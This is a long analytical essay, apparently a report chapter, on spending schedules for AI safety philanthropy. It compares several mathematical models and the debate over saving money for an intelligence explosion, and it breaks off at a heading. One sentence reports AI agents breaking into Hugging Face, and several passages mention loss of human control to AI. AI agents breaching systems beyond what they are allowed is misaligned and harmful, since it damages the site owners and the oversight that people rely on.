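Strong evidence can also arrive with little time left to use it. In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) reported in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that their timelines had become only slightly shorter. Kokotajlo, whose timelines were the shortest, gave even odds of a superhuman AI researcher before 2029. Less than three months later, METR's findings implied, by the forecasters' calculation, that AI was speeding up progress at Anthropic by a factor of about 1.7. Even Kokotajlo's version of their model had given less than a 4% chance of a speed-up that large by November. If their new forecast is right, outsiders who waited for this evidence had between two and fourteen months' notice.

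Better access to the labs would resolve only some of the uncertainty about when AGI will arrive. METR found that much of the evidence Anthropic redacted had several plausible interpretations, and Anthropic's own researchers were unsure how to interpret it. In August, Ord told Wiblin that his median estimate was still 2038 but that he couldn't rule out transformative AI within nine months.

Ord doubts that the uncertainty will go away before AGI arrives, when only hurried and clumsy responses will be left. He also criticizes officials who pick whichever credible timeline suits them, comparing them to a mayor who hears that the local volcano has a 20% chance of erupting next year and carries on as if it won't.

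Waiting for better forecasts is more useful to those who can act on them quickly. A lab can move computing power to a more urgent project within days. If a foundation needs 18 months to find and train researchers, it would have had to start in May 2026, six months before METR published its report, to have them ready by November 2027.

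## What spending schedules do the mathematical models recommend?

To decide how much to spend each year, a foundation that can't wait for better forecasts can guess how fast its investments will grow, when AGI will arrive and how much research alignment needs. A mathematical model can then calculate which spending schedule would do the most good if those guesses were right. Two such models give very different results. Dickens (2021) calculated a rate of 5% of capital a year for a median AGI date ten years away. Cook and Corlouer (2022), in *The optimal timing of spending on AGI safety work*, calculated 25% to 35% for a median date eight years away.

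### Keeping some money for after AGI

Dickens treats everyone who funds AI safety research as one group with a fixed sum of money. Once a decade, for two centuries, the group chooses how much to spend on research and invests the rest. AGI arrives at an unknown date. If the group has paid for enough research by then, humanity survives and the group can spend its remaining money on whatever good opportunities exist. Otherwise, everyone dies. The amount of research needed is also unknown, so Dickens gives both the AGI date and the required spending a log-normal distribution, which allows values many times larger than the median.

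Averaged over the possible dates, the group tries to maximize

chance of survival × ln(money left)

If the median AGI date is around 2050, which was about 30 years away at the time, spending under the best plan peaks at about 3% of capital a year. The group spends nothing in decades when AGI is very unlikely, spends the most within a few decades of the median, and spends less if the median passes without AGI. If the median is a century away, the group spends nothing for 50 years and then about 1% a year. If the median is a decade away, it spends 5% a year for the first decade and 1% to 2% after that.

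Spending at a rate of 5% a year uses up about half of the capital in ten years. A group facing an even chance of AGI within the decade still keeps the other half, partly because AGI may come much later and partly because leftover money has value in the model. Suppose the group has $1 billion, and that spending $300 million on research gives a 60% chance of survival while spending $900 million gives 70%. The model multiplies the chance of survival by the logarithm of the money left, in millions. The cheaper plan scores 0.6 × ln(700), or 3.9, and the more expensive one scores 0.7 × ln(100), or 3.2. The group therefore chooses the cheaper plan, accepting a risk of extinction ten percentage points higher in order to have more money left.

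In an earlier draft, Dickens gave leftover money no value and only minimized the chance of extinction. With that goal, the group spent a much larger share of its budget each decade, and under some conditions it spent everything at a certain point. He changed the goal because he thought it made the question trivial, since a group that can spend money only on safety research will spend a lot on it.

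The new version's answer, though, depends on the unit of money, because the logarithm of one unit is zero, which is also the value of extinction. If the group in the example counts its money in dollars instead of millions, the cheaper plan scores 12.2 and the more expensive one 12.9, so the group should now spend the $900 million, even though only the unit has changed. This doesn't affect Dickens's main conclusion, that shorter timelines call for faster spending, since he reached it with both versions. But a funder who mainly wants to prevent extinction shouldn't put much weight on the 3% and the 5%. Dickens called his model a toy, and he thought it more likely than not that the best rate was higher than the rate at which funders concerned with the long-term future were then spending.

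He also assumed that the group can immediately turn any amount of money into research, so in his model a group that waits loses nothing by having to spend a very large sum in a single decade. Real funders run out of good researchers and proposals long before they run out of money. His calculation for labor, in which the field did no research before 2050, used the same program.

### Why a funder should spread its spending

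Cook and Corlouer's model includes these diminishing returns. In its simplest form it has three equations:

M′ = rM − x

R′ = x^η

P = 1 / (1 + e^(−l(R − R0)))

M is the funder's money, which grows at the rate r and shrinks by the yearly spending x. R is the stock of research, and R′ is the amount a year of spending adds to it. P is the chance that AGI goes well if it arrives when the stock is R. P follows an S-shaped curve that reaches 50% when R equals R0, and l determines how steep the curve is. The funder looks for the spending schedule with the highest average P, weighting each possible AGI date by its probability and giving no value to money left over at the end.

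The exponent η determines how quickly returns diminish. At η = 1 they don't diminish, and at lower values each extra dollar spent in the same year adds less than the one before. (Sempere and Trammell reverse the scale, so their η = 0 means returns don't diminish.) Cook and Corlouer guess that η is 0.3 for research, so doubling a year's spending produces only 23% more.

Suppose a funder has $100 million. If it spends everything in one year, it gets 100^0.3, or 4.0 units of research. If it spends $20 million a year for five years, it gets 5 × 20^0.3, or 12.3 units, which is 3.1 times as much. Spreading a budget evenly over n years multiplies the research by n^(1 − η), where η is the exponent, 0.3 here. To produce 12.3 units in a single year, the funder would need about $4.3 billion, or 43 times its budget. No ordinary investment could grow that much in five years, so saving everything for one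 final burst of research could match steady spending only if prices fell very steeply or returns diminished much more slowly.

By the same calculation, the funder should not spend everything today. Suppose its investments grow at 10% a year and it knows that AGI will arrive in exactly ten years. A dollar kept for another year becomes about $1.10, so the funder should move money to later years until an extra dollar spent in any year buys about 10% less research than one spent the year before. The research an extra dollar buys is proportional to x^(−0.7), so spending should rise at about 14% a year, or r / (1 − η). Spending would start at 8.0% of the funder's capital a year. It would start at 18% if AGI were five years away and at 3.2% if AGI were twenty years away.

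### Between 5% and 35% a year

Nobody knows when AGI will arrive, and safety funders pay for more than research. In the full version of Cook and Corlouer's model, a single funder controls all the money meant for reducing AI risk and divides it between research and influence. Influence is how much control safety-minded people have over how developers build AGI, through personal connections or policy. Cook and Corlouer assume that influence halves every 2.8 years if nobody adds to it, while research loses only 3% of its value a year. They also expect competition to make influence up to 50 times as expensive as it was in 2015.

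The table shows the average share of capital that the funder should spend each year from 2022 to 2030. The figure in parentheses is the gain in the chance of success compared with spending 4% of capital a year forever.

| Difficulty of making AGI go well | Median AGI date 2030 | Median 2040 | Median 2050 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 25% (38% better) | 18% (18% better) | 15% (12% better) |
| Medium | 30% (39% better) | 12% (15% better) | 10% (12% better) |
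| Hard | 35% (12% better) | 8% (6% better) | 5% (2% better) |

If AGI had arrived in 2022, its chance of going well would have been 25% in the easy case, 10% in the medium case, and 4% in the hard case. Roughly half of the spending goes to research and half to influence, so a funder who pays only for alignment research shouldn't apply the full rates to its own budget.

Longer timelines lower the recommended spending rate at every level of difficulty. With a median AGI date of 2030, a harder problem calls for faster spending, but with a median of 2040 or 2050 it calls for slower spending. A likely reason is that preparation adds little to the chance of success at first. In the hard case, one more unit adds about 0.2 percentage points at the start and about 1.25 points in the middle of the success curve, where it is steepest. A funder that expects AGI to be decades away has time to let its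 money grow until it can pay for enough preparation to reach the steep part, but one that expects AGI in eight years does not.

The amount of money matters for the same reason. With a tenth of the assumed $4 billion, the funder should save, because it can't yet reach the steep part of the curve. With ten times as much, it should spend a much larger share each year. Two funders with identical views about AGI could therefore need different spending rates because one field has more money than the other.

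Cook and Corlouer estimated that funders were spending at most 3% of their capital a year on AI risk, and they concluded that this was too little. The best schedule does 5% to 15% better than spending only what investments earn, but the gain is modest in absolute terms. With their default inputs, the best schedule gives about a 32% chance of success (slightly discounted for other catastrophes that could come first), so a 15% improvement on a worse schedule would add about four percentage points. Losing half of the money at the start would lower the chance by ten points.

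The recommended rates also fall when the model accounts for the funder's uncertainty. A month after publishing the model, Cook let nearly all the inputs vary at random and looked for simple rules that worked well on average. The best constant spending rate was 4% to 6% a year. If the rate could change once, in 2030, the best choice was about 8% before and 6% after. These rates are much closer to Dickens's than most of those in the table. Cook warned that he had used few samples, but his rates are probably a better guide for a funder with no firm view about timelines or difficulty.

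One result surprised the two researchers. They changed the research equation to

R′ = x^η × R^α

so that existing research affects the cost of new research. If α is positive, earlier results open up many problems that people can work on at the same time, and research gets cheaper. If α is negative, progress increasingly depends on a few bottlenecks and research gets more expensive, which is how they represent serial research. Both changes led to faster spending than α = 0. Cook and Corlouer had expected this for parallel research but not for serial research, and they left the explanation to later work.

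The comparison may not isolate the intended effect, because changing α also changes how much research a dollar buys from the start. With a stock of 25 units, α = −0.5 cuts the output of any given budget to a fifth. The test also represents something different from Soares's 25-year chains, which take just as long however much anyone spends. An η close to zero represents those better. At η = 0, research advances by one unit a year at any level of spending above zero, so the funder can't make up for a lost year by spending more.

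### What a warning would be worth

Funders might find out shortly before AGI that it is coming. Cook and Corlouer call this a fire alarm, and in their model the funder then learns the exact arrival date. If the alarm comes six months ahead and the funder spends 10% of its money in that time, the value of the best schedule rises by 36%. With a year's warning and 20% of the money, it rises by 56%. The shares are small because funders may doubt that the alarm is real, hold assets they can't sell quickly, or be unable to make grants fast enough.

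In the model, a funder who will get a warning spends faster even before it arrives, rather than saving more for it. This may be because the warning, like extra money, brings the steep part of the success curve within reach. Cook and Corlouer concluded that it is important to recognize when AGI is close and to have a plan for the time that remains.

They don't expect a warning period to be good for research, so they lower the exponent η from 0.3 to 0.05 for that period, which means doubling the spending adds only 3.5% to the research. People might panic, the useful work might happen only inside secure labs, and researchers who think AGI is near might not care much about money. But they also note that everyone would have a clearer idea of what AGI looks like and could carry out plans made earlier. With η this low, money saved for the last six months can't do much for research, though it may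 still buy some influence.

In a comment on the Effective Altruism Forum, Trammell pointed out a mistake in this part of the model. The value of spending after the alarm, relative to spending before it, depends on the unit of money. If a funder spends $400 million a year and the model counts in millions, research output is 400^0.3, or 6.0, before the alarm and 400^0.05, or 1.3, after it. Counted in billions, the figures are 0.76 and 0.96, so spending appears more productive after the alarm. Cook replied that the main results assume no alarm, and that because he counts in millions, a lower exponent does reduce output as he intended. The mistake therefore doesn't affect the table of spending rates, but the gains of 36% and 56% come from the part with the mistake and are less reliable.

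Real warnings are also less clear than the one in the model, as the disagreement among forecasters over METR's report on Anthropic shows.

### Objections and old inputs

Trammell thought the model was largely on the right track for someone who could allocate the whole AI safety budget, but that its mistakes were large enough to make its numbers unreliable. His more basic reservation was that funders who control only part of the budget have to consider how other funders will respond, which turns the problem into a game. His own model treats patient and impatient funders as players in such a game. Cook accepted the point but thought that AI safety funders have similar enough goals that treating them as one big funder is a reasonable approximation.

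Another reader of the Forum post was tempted to fund weaker projects for the gains the model predicts, but also felt that lowering the bar so far would be a terrible idea, which would mean that something in the model was wrong. In the model, more spending always produces a little more research, but a real movement that spends carelessly could get a reputation for waste, and funders may already have paid for every project that does more good than harm. If so, the best rate could be well below the one in the table until somebody develops better projects. Cook and Corlouer partly anticipated this, acknowledging that funders seemed short of people to vet grants and of good projects that could absorb more money. They also acknowledged that returns might diminish less sharply once grantmakers had built more capacity, but their model keeps η the same in every year.

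Readers also questioned an alternative version, in which a funder has a stock of things that grow, such as skills, people and trust, and uses some of it up on short-lived work like adding safety features to current systems. The best plan in this version uses up the stock fastest after the most likely AGI date because, Cook and Corlouer explain, the stock is still growing faster than the chance of AGI is falling. One reader found this so strange that they wondered whether it counted against the whole model. This result does show how strongly an assumed growth rate of 20% to 40% a year favors waiting. Assumed growth also strongly favored waiting in Dickens's calculation for labor.

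Cook and Corlouer considered their model's biggest weakness to be that it leaves out research the funder doesn't pay for. If academics or AI companies are going to solve most of the problem, the funder's schedule hardly matters. The omission has become more serious since 2022, because much of the relevant work now takes place inside large companies.

The model also takes about 40 inputs, most of them guesses. Cook, who supplied them, said he had spent at least five minutes thinking about each, "sometimes no more." Several are now out of date. The $4 billion was a rough share of an estimated $32 billion in the effective altruism movement. More than half of that $32 billion was the fortune of Sam Bankman-Fried, whose crypto exchange FTX collapsed weeks later. The assumed growth in capital, 20% a year at first, came from the same boom.

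The dates in the table are also closer now. In 2022, the columns represented median AGI dates 8, 18 and 28 years away. Ord's current median of 2038 is 12 years away, so his timelines fall between the first two columns. Someone who now expects AGI by 2030 has half as much time as the first column assumes and would presumably need to spend even faster.

### The last 18 months

An AI lab close to AGI has little use for investment returns and must instead decide when to use its computing for safety research. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) models an 18-month takeoff, which begins when AI can do the lab's programming and ends when AI surpasses the top human experts. At the start, the lab uses 50% of its computing to develop more capable models, 5% to do safety research and 45% to serve customers. Its total computing doubles every six months.

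The danger in the model is that people permanently lose control of AI. Each month's danger depends on how capable the AI is and how fast it is improving, multiplied by e^(−S), where S is the stock of safety knowledge. Adding 0.69 to S halves all the danger that is still to come. Each month of research adds

0.086 × (½ + ½ × √(s / 5%))

to S, where s is the share of computing that goes to safety. Half of the learning at the usual 5% share needs no dedicated computing, because the lab learns some things simply by studying the models it has deployed. The other half has diminishing returns, so nearly tripling the share to 14.8% speeds up learning by only 36%.

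Gan finds that if the lab takes the extra computing for safety from its customers, so that capabilities advance on the same dates as before, safety should get more computing relative to customers early in the takeoff than late. This is because knowledge gained in the first month reduces the danger in all 18 months, while knowledge gained in the last month reduces very little. Most of the danger also comes late. Under Gan's growth assumptions, the lab takes about 15 months to get halfway to the final level of capability and three more to finish, and three quarters of the danger falls in the second half.

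Customers also lose less when the lab takes computing from them early. After a year the lab has four times as much computing. Because the value of the service rises with the square root of computing, customers lose about twice as much value if the lab takes the same share then. Improvements in the models they use increase the loss further.

Gan assumes that without extra safety work, the chance of catastrophe is 75%, and that customers give up 11.5% of the services they would have received during the takeoff. If the lab spends this budget evenly, safety gets 14.8% of computing throughout and the risk falls to 57.7%. If the lab instead gives safety 26% for roughly the first 12 months and 5% for the last six, the risk falls to 52.1%. By month 12, this plan has reduced the remaining danger by about a quarter more than the even plan has. A twelve-step plan, which lowers the share from more than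 a third of computing at the beginning to 5% by about month 15, reduces the risk to 51.0%. Timing accounts for nearly 7 of the 24 percentage points by which this plan reduces the risk. If the initial risk is 25%, the even plan lowers it to 16.3% and the twelve-step plan to 13.8%.

The lab could also slow its capabilities work to give safety research more time before each dangerous level. With this small budget, slowing down lowers the risk by less than one additional point in the twelve-step plans. When customers can give up six times as much, it lowers the risk by another 9 to 16 points, and the lab should make most of the cuts at the start.

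A lab may do better to delay safety work if safety research becomes much more productive as models improve. In Gan's model, waiting can be better only if productivity rises more than 3.2-fold over the takeoff. This minimum is the square root of ten, because the quality of the service to customers rises tenfold and its value rises with the square root of quality. The productivity gain must also outweigh both the growth in computing and the decline in the danger left to prevent. The threefold rise Gan tested is too small to favor waiting at any point in the takeoff. A tenfold rise, like the one the model assumes for capability research, would exceed the minimum but might still not be enough.

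The argument for working early is stronger than the estimate of how much the work would achieve. The baseline figures of 75% and 25% are assumptions. Gan took the 75% from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, along with a judgment that Gan interprets as meaning that a 12-month pause at the start would cut the risk to 40%. Gan uses that judgment to set how productive safety research is in the model. If research is only a quarter as productive, the risk is 97.9% without extra safety work and 96.8% with a steady 14.5% of computing devoted to it. Gan also assumes that the danger ends with the takeoff. If it continues afterwards at full strength, the same plan leaves a 99% chance of catastrophe.

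### How the models treat cheap AI labor

Dickens's spending rates are lower than most of Cook and Corlouer's, mainly because his group wants to have money left after AGI, when Cook and Corlouer's funder would have no use for it. Their funder also faces diminishing returns within each year, which discourage it from leaving too much of the work until later, and the rising price of influence is another reason to spend sooner. Gan's lab has only 18 months and faces most of the danger near the end, so knowledge gained early protects against nearly all of that danger.

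The standard versions of all three models leave out the main argument for waiting, that AI will make alignment research much cheaper. In Dickens's model, the amount of money needed to make AGI safe is uncertain but doesn't fall as AI improves. Cook and Corlouer assume that AI progress has no effect on safety research. They suggest that users who expect a period with very capable AI tools could raise the returns to research during the fire alarm, but their own setting makes those returns much worse than usual. In Gan's model, better AI makes capability research ten times as fast, but a given share of computing produces the same amount of safety knowledge in the last month as in the first.

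So these models can't settle the dispute between people who want to spend now and people who want to wait for AI labor. It is possible to see roughly what they leave out by adding a falling price to Cook and Corlouer's simplest equations. If the price of research falls at a yearly rate q, the research equation becomes

R′ = (x × e^(qt))^η

and for a funder who knows that AGI will arrive in T years, the best plan starts by spending this share of its capital a year:

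g / (e^(gT) − 1), where g = (r + ηq) / (1 − η) − r

The table uses investment returns of 10% a year and compares a constant price with one that halves every year.

| Price of research and value of η | AGI in 5 years | AGI in 10 years |
|---|---|---|
| Constant price, η = 0.3 | 17.9% | 8.0% |
| Price halves every year, η = 0.3 | 7.6% | 1.2% |
| Constant price, η = 0.6 | 13.4% | 4.3% |
| Price halves every year, η = 0.6 | 0.3% | under 0.01% |

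A falling price lowers the starting rate in every case, by an amount that depends on η. With η = 0.3, a funder who expects AGI in five years should still start by spending 7.6% a year, well above the 3% that Cook and Corlouer estimated for 2022. With η = 0.6, the same funder should save nearly everything at first.

AI labor could change η as well as the price. Returns diminish partly because good researchers are hard to find, and a funder doesn't have to recruit AI systems. If the shortage of researchers is the main obstacle, η will rise as AI takes over the work, and saving will become much more attractive. If the main obstacle is the small number of people who can choose good projects and check the results, η will stay low, and spending a lot of money late will achieve little. The agents that Kirgis and colleagues tested still had money left when they failed, which fits the second possibility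 better, at least for open-ended research.

The table also makes waiting look better than it should, because it assumes that the whole cost of a result, including experiments and checking, halves every year and that the funder knows when AGI will arrive. A funder who starts at 0.3% because it expects AGI in five years will have done almost no research if AGI arrives in two.

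## Should large donors hold their money until AI can do the research?

The owners of some very large new fortunes now have to decide how fast to spend them. At the end of July 2026, the philosopher Will MacAskill, a senior research fellow at Forethought, argued that large donors should invest most of their money and spend it during the intelligence explosion. About a week later, Manifund, a grantmaking nonprofit, replied in *Contra MacAskill on saving money for the intelligence explosion* that donors should spend far more before then.

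### MacAskill's case for saving

Forethought's *Should Philanthropists Save Their Money for the Intelligence Explosion?* is a conversation between MacAskill and his colleague Tom Davidson about early-stage research. It first argues that a donor who takes transformative AI seriously should expect her investments to grow enormously, plausibly 10 to 100 times, because the market doesn't seem to have priced in what AI will do.

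Returns that high would outweigh most of the other terms in the basic rule. If money grows tenfold and a dollar is as useful later as it is now, saving does better unless the chance of losing the money or spending it too late is above 90%. So a critic of saving has to doubt the returns or show that a dollar will be much less useful later, because merely showing that saving is risky isn't enough.

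One reader of Manifund's essay doubted the returns, writing that if they were that easy to get, everyone in a position to follow MacAskill's advice should start a competitor to Jane Street, a very profitable trading firm. Manifund defended MacAskill on this point, arguing that obvious AI investments such as Anthropic and the chipmaker Nvidia have done very well over the last couple of years. But they would have to keep doing so from a much higher base. Anthropic went public in November at a valuation of $1.5 trillion, according to *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* (Pollard, 2026). A hundredfold rise would take it to $150 trillion, more than the world now produces in a year. The top of MacAskill's range therefore requires an economy many times larger than today's.

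MacAskill also rejects the assumption, built into Cook and Corlouer's model, that AGI is a hard deadline for spending. He thinks donors should spend most of their money during the intelligence explosion, when AI systems could do the jobs that charities now struggle to fill, letting charities grow without recruiting. He also expects prices to shift as intellectual work becomes cheap, creating a period of "crazy philanthropic bargains" for anyone who adapts faster than large institutions.

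The plan depends heavily on removing the hiring bottleneck. Suppose a $1 billion fund grows to $10 billion and its owner wants to spend it within 18 months, the length of the takeoff in Gan's model. She would have to give away about $560 million a month. Coefficient Giving's *AI Safety and Security Need More Funders* (2025) estimated that philanthropic funding for climate work, at $9 billion to $15 billion a year, was about 20 times the funding for AI safety and security, which implies $450 million to $750 million for AI safety and security in all of 2024. Today's grantmakers and researchers couldn't absorb anywhere near $560 million a month, so AI would have to do most of the work, including much of the grantmaking.

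The case for waiting is much weaker for small donors, presumably because someone with $10,000 can give it all to the best project available, while someone with $10 billion soon runs into diminishing returns. MacAskill and Davidson also discuss ways the argument could fail even for large donors. New money could crowd out theirs, a sudden rush of spending could attract grifters or distort the field, and a richer world might offer worse opportunities to do good. Donors' values could also change while they wait. MacAskill himself worries that giving well on a large scale may depend on real-world lessons that have to be learned one after another, which no amount of AI labor could speed up.

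That worry may explain why he doesn't want donors to stop giving. Manifund quotes him describing three options for donors: ordinary giving, investing to give more later, and spending now on things that will make later giving larger, faster and more effective. He thinks the third often looks best. GiveDirectly, a charity that sends cash to poor households, is already preparing this way. Its recipients need mobile phones, which it offers for about $15 each, so this year it secured investments in a supply chain that could provide many more. An alignment funder could do something similar by giving AI research agents small budgets now and learning to tell their good results from bad ones before giving them a hundred times as much.

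### How much to spend before 2030

In a draft that Manifund saw, MacAskill estimated that a large donor might want to give away 5% of its current philanthropic budget before the end of 2029. Manifund thinks the share should be 30% to 50%. For a donor with $10 billion, MacAskill's figure comes to about $150 million a year from August 2026, and Manifund's to between $900 million and $1.5 billion. At Manifund's rate, this donor alone would spend more each year than all AI safety philanthropists spent in 2024.

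Two people who agree about investment returns could still end up this far apart. Let f be the share of the budget that the donor spends before the explosion, and let the rest grow m-fold. As in Cook and Corlouer's model, spending x in either period produces x^η of research. If a unit of research is worth the same in both periods, the best plan satisfies

f / (1 − f) = m^(−η / (1 − η))

With a tenfold return, the donor should spend 27% early if η is 0.3, the value Cook and Corlouer guessed for research. The early share falls to 9% at η = 0.5 and 3% at η = 0.6. MacAskill's 5% corresponds to an η of about 0.56, and Manifund's 30% to about 0.27. A 50% share would require either returns that diminish so sharply that extra money buys almost nothing, or research that is worth more before the explosion than during it. With a hundredfold return, the early share is 12% at η = 0.3 and 1% at η = 0.5.

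The end of 2029 is also an awkward date for MacAskill's argument. He wrote his draft before METR's report on Anthropic, which led Lifland and colleagues to predict that a superhuman AI researcher would probably arrive in 2027. If they are right, the intelligence explosion could begin next year. A donor who wanted to spend most of her money during it might then have to do so well before 2030, so she could accept MacAskill's whole argument and still reject the 5%.

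### If everyone's money grows

Manifund's main reply is that growth in other donors' giving may crowd out a donor who waits. Manifund assumes that a gift's impact is proportional to its share of all philanthropic funding, which is close to Cotton-Barratt's logarithmic assumption. A donor who gives $1 billion this year might supply half of the total. If her fund and everyone else's giving both grow tenfold, she will later give $10 billion out of $20 billion, which is still half, so she gains nothing by waiting.

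New donors make waiting worse for her. Manifund supposes that they will bring in another $100 billion a year, all of it held in AI shares, so it also grows tenfold, to $1 trillion a year. Her $10 billion is then 1% of the total, and she would have had about fifty times the impact by giving immediately. A hundredfold return wouldn't help, because the other donors would get it too.

The assumption that they own the same shares looks right, since most of the new money comes from two AI companies. Anthropic's seven co-founders have pledged 80% of their equity, worth $112 billion at the offering price. In Anthropic's *Investing in the public benefit* (2026), the company committed a further 5% of its shares to a new fund, subject to stockholders' approval. That is about $75 billion at the same price, and the board can add another 2% of the shares for every 50% rise in the company's value above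 a baseline. The OpenAI Foundation owns 26% of OpenAI. Ransohoff (2026), in *The third wave of American philanthropy*, valued the stake at about $220 billion in May. (Olson (2026), in *How AI giants will reshape global philanthropy*, put it at $130 billion in October, a figure that seems to rest on an older valuation of OpenAI.)

Together these come to about $407 billion. This excludes donations by Anthropic's staff. About half of them take part in the company's donation matching, and many can't sell or donate most of their shares until next spring.

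It is much less certain how quickly the owners will give this money away. Asterisk's *What should we do about all this AI money?* records a July discussion between Alexander Berger, who runs the large funder Coefficient Giving, and Rob Reich, a political theorist at Stanford. Berger thought $400 billion in assets and spending of 10% a year, or $40 billion, were reasonable rough figures, but he stressed that the range of possible outcomes was very wide. Reich pointed out that in earlier waves of new wealth, even after public efforts to encourage giving, the rich gave away only 1% to 1.5% a year, which would be $4 billion to $6 billion on assets of $400 billion. Manifund's $100 billion a year would require the owners to spend a quarter of those assets every year.

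Only part of the money will go to AI safety, and nobody knows how much. Anthropic plans to keep its safety and interpretability research inside the company, because that work also has commercial value. The fund's suggested uses are donations to nonprofits, direct payments to particular groups and help for workers displaced by AI. The table is based on four assumptions: new donors hold $400 billion, they put a tenth of what they spend into AI safety, current AI safety giving is $600 million a year (the middle of the 2024 range), and everyone's money grows tenfold before the explosion.

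| New donors spend each year | AI safety giving during the explosion | Value of a saved dollar if impact is proportional to share (given now = 1) | Value of a saved dollar if η = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | $6 billion a year | 1.0 | 3.2 |
| 1% of their assets | $10 billion a year | 0.6 | 2.4 |
| 10% of their assets | $46 billion a year | 0.13 | 1.1 |

If impact depends only on a donor's share, saving is never better than giving now, and it is nearly eight times worse when the new donors spend quickly. If returns diminish more slowly, saving is better in every row, though only slightly in the last. So Manifund's argument is strong for work that depends on a few people with good judgment, where extra money soon achieves little, but weaker for experiments that AI systems could run in almost any quantity.

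The right choice also depends on when other donors spend. In Trammell's model of several funders, a patient funder saves because impatient ones already fund the early work. In AI safety, much of the new money will probably arrive late even if its owners are impatient, because they have to wait to sell their shares and then find people to make the grants. So a donor who already has cash can do more by funding the early work than by waiting.

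Coefficient Giving seems to reason this way about global health. In July it raised its commitment to GiveWell to $1 billion because it expected much more money for such work in the future. According to *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom* (Smith, 2026), the funder is on track to give away $2 billion this year across all its causes, and by September it had spent more than twice as much as in all of 2025.

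Other donors have a further reason to give early in AI safety. Coefficient Giving wrote last year that it could usually point them to grants 2 to 5 times as cost-effective as its main funder's marginal AI safety grants, partly because many organizations, especially in policy, don't want to depend on a single source of money. This advantage will probably shrink as more donors arrive, and it doesn't outweigh a tenfold return on its own. Against that return, a grant that is 5 times as cost-effective beats saving only if each dollar becomes less than half as useful by the time the donor spends it. For a grant that is twice as cost-effective, each dollar would have to become less than a fifth as useful.

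The new money might also never appear. For the Effective Altruism Forum's Funding Strategy Week in November, Austin Chen shared questions he had put to a few knowledgeable people (*Open questions in AI safety grantmaking*, 2026). The first was how likely the leading labs were to lose something like 80% of their value within two years. One person reported an estimate of 10% from Claude and would have guessed higher. Chen suspected that the field's existing funders were also heavily invested in AI, in which case old and new money would shrink together. Someone else wondered whether this mattered, since funding might be worth much less in a world where AI had stalled. These answers suggest that a donor with savings outside AI could become unusually important after a crash, though they don't settle how fast a donor should spend.

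### Will money still matter during the explosion?

Manifund also objects that MacAskill is describing a world in which people have already lost influence. To Manifund, waiting until AI is better and then giving it hundreds of billions of dollars to solve alignment sounds like letting AI take over. It would rather expand the use of AI for good while people still have some control.

Carol N (2026) posted Manifund's essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, where a commenter, Denkenberger, quoted a harsher response from Mowshowitz. Mowshowitz wrote that anyone who expects an intelligence explosion soon should spend their philanthropic money as quickly as possible to make it go well. He thinks saved money will achieve far less, because by the time donors spend it, either everyone will be dead, people will have lost in some other way, or things will be going well and funding will be plentiful. He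 also dislikes investing in AI, which may speed up the danger the money is meant to reduce. But he accepts that donors can hedge across different futures.

These possibilities leave out the period that matters most to MacAskill, when AI systems can already do good research and the outcome is still undecided. Carlsmith expects such a period. But it may last only months. In Gan's model, safety knowledge gained early in an 18-month takeoff prevents much more danger than knowledge gained late, so a donor who took a year to recognize the takeoff and organize her grants would miss most of the benefit. Mowshowitz's objection is more convincing the shorter the period is.

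Carol N replied that MacAskill and Mowshowitz care about different outcomes. MacAskill thinks some futures in which humanity survives are vastly better than others, so aiming for the best ones is worth more than reducing the risk of extinction. For example, suppose humanity has an 80% chance of surviving, and the average future in which it survives is a fifth as good as the best one. The expected value is 0.8 × 0.2, or 0.16 of the best possible. Raising the chance of survival by five percentage points adds 0.01, while raising the average quality by five points, from 0.20 to 0.25, adds 0.04.

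Those figures are only an illustration, and they don't show whether a donor can improve the quality of the future as easily as the chance of survival. Still, Carol N's explanation makes sense of MacAskill's patience. Donors may see more clearly how to influence the long-term future once the explosion has begun. But the explanation gives little reason to postpone alignment research, because that research is mainly meant to raise the chance that people keep control.

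Reich also expects rapid change but comes to nearly the opposite conclusion. If AGI is 10 or 20 years away and brings the abundance that AI company leaders describe, fewer causes may need philanthropic money by then, so the case for spending it now becomes much stronger. This argument applies best to poverty, because a cash transfer helps a poor family this year, but the family might not need it by 2040.

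### Alignment research and other causes

In October, MacAskill returned to the subject with Mia Taylor, a research fellow at Forethought. Forethought's *How Philanthropy Might Help Us Reach Better Futures* (2026) covers problems other than AI takeover, the case for spending on AI labor during the explosion, how donors might spend after superintelligence arrives, and why they should consider letting others direct much of their giving. Much of this matters only if alignment has gone well enough that people are still making the decisions.

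The July conversation's examples of research that donors could pay AI systems to speed up include interpretability (the study of what happens inside AI models) and population ethics, which asks how to compare outcomes with different numbers of people. These call for different schedules. Population ethics needs no laboratory, and its answers may not be urgent until people make lasting decisions about the future, so a donor who cares about it has good reason to wait for AI systems that can do it well. But a lab needs interpretability when it decides whether to trust the AI systems that will do the rest of its research. If donors hold back all their interpretability money until those systems arrive, the lab will have to rely on them before it has good ways to check them.

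Other causes have their own timetables. Denkenberger pointed out that preparing for a nuclear winter takes a long time, because it involves growing plants under simulated conditions and building pilot factories, and that the risk of nuclear war may rise as AGI gets close. Elections take place on fixed dates, and Manifund cites them as one way donors could usefully spend more than the hundreds of millions of dollars a year that MacAskill considers worth spending now. It expects spending on the 2026 American election to reach $20 billion and thinks that having wise leaders during the intelligence explosion would be extremely valuable. It also suggests giving $100 million to its own regranting program, in which individuals choose the grants, or buying Hampshire College.

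Those suggestions show that a donor can spend a lot of money quickly, but not that alignment research can use it. Of the three, only the regranting program is likely to fund such research. The 30% to 50% is a proposal for a donor's entire budget, and someone who gives only to alignment might reasonably spend less before the explosion if good projects run out. That donor also has more reason than most to save some money, because AI systems may soon be able to run large batches of well-specified alignment experiments, and someone will have to pay for the computing.

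Before then, her money can pay for work that AI labor will come too late to do. In July, after AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models, OpenAI called in two main outside groups to analyze the breach. One was Redwood Research, which Coefficient Giving had helped start and had given $36 million the previous November. Berger told Smith that this kind of infrastructure clearly wouldn't exist without philanthropy. If Redwood's funders had saved their money until July, they would have had more to spend, but Redwood wouldn't have existed to help OpenAI.

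## What could stop saved resources from ever being used?

Trammell guessed that patient donors face a 0.5% yearly risk of non-use. He was thinking of foundations and religious orders that had already survived for a long time, so the figure is probably too low for a new fund. It is surely too low for someone who got rich from a single AI company, has never run a foundation and plans to spend most of her money during an intelligence explosion that may last only months.

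### How savings disappear

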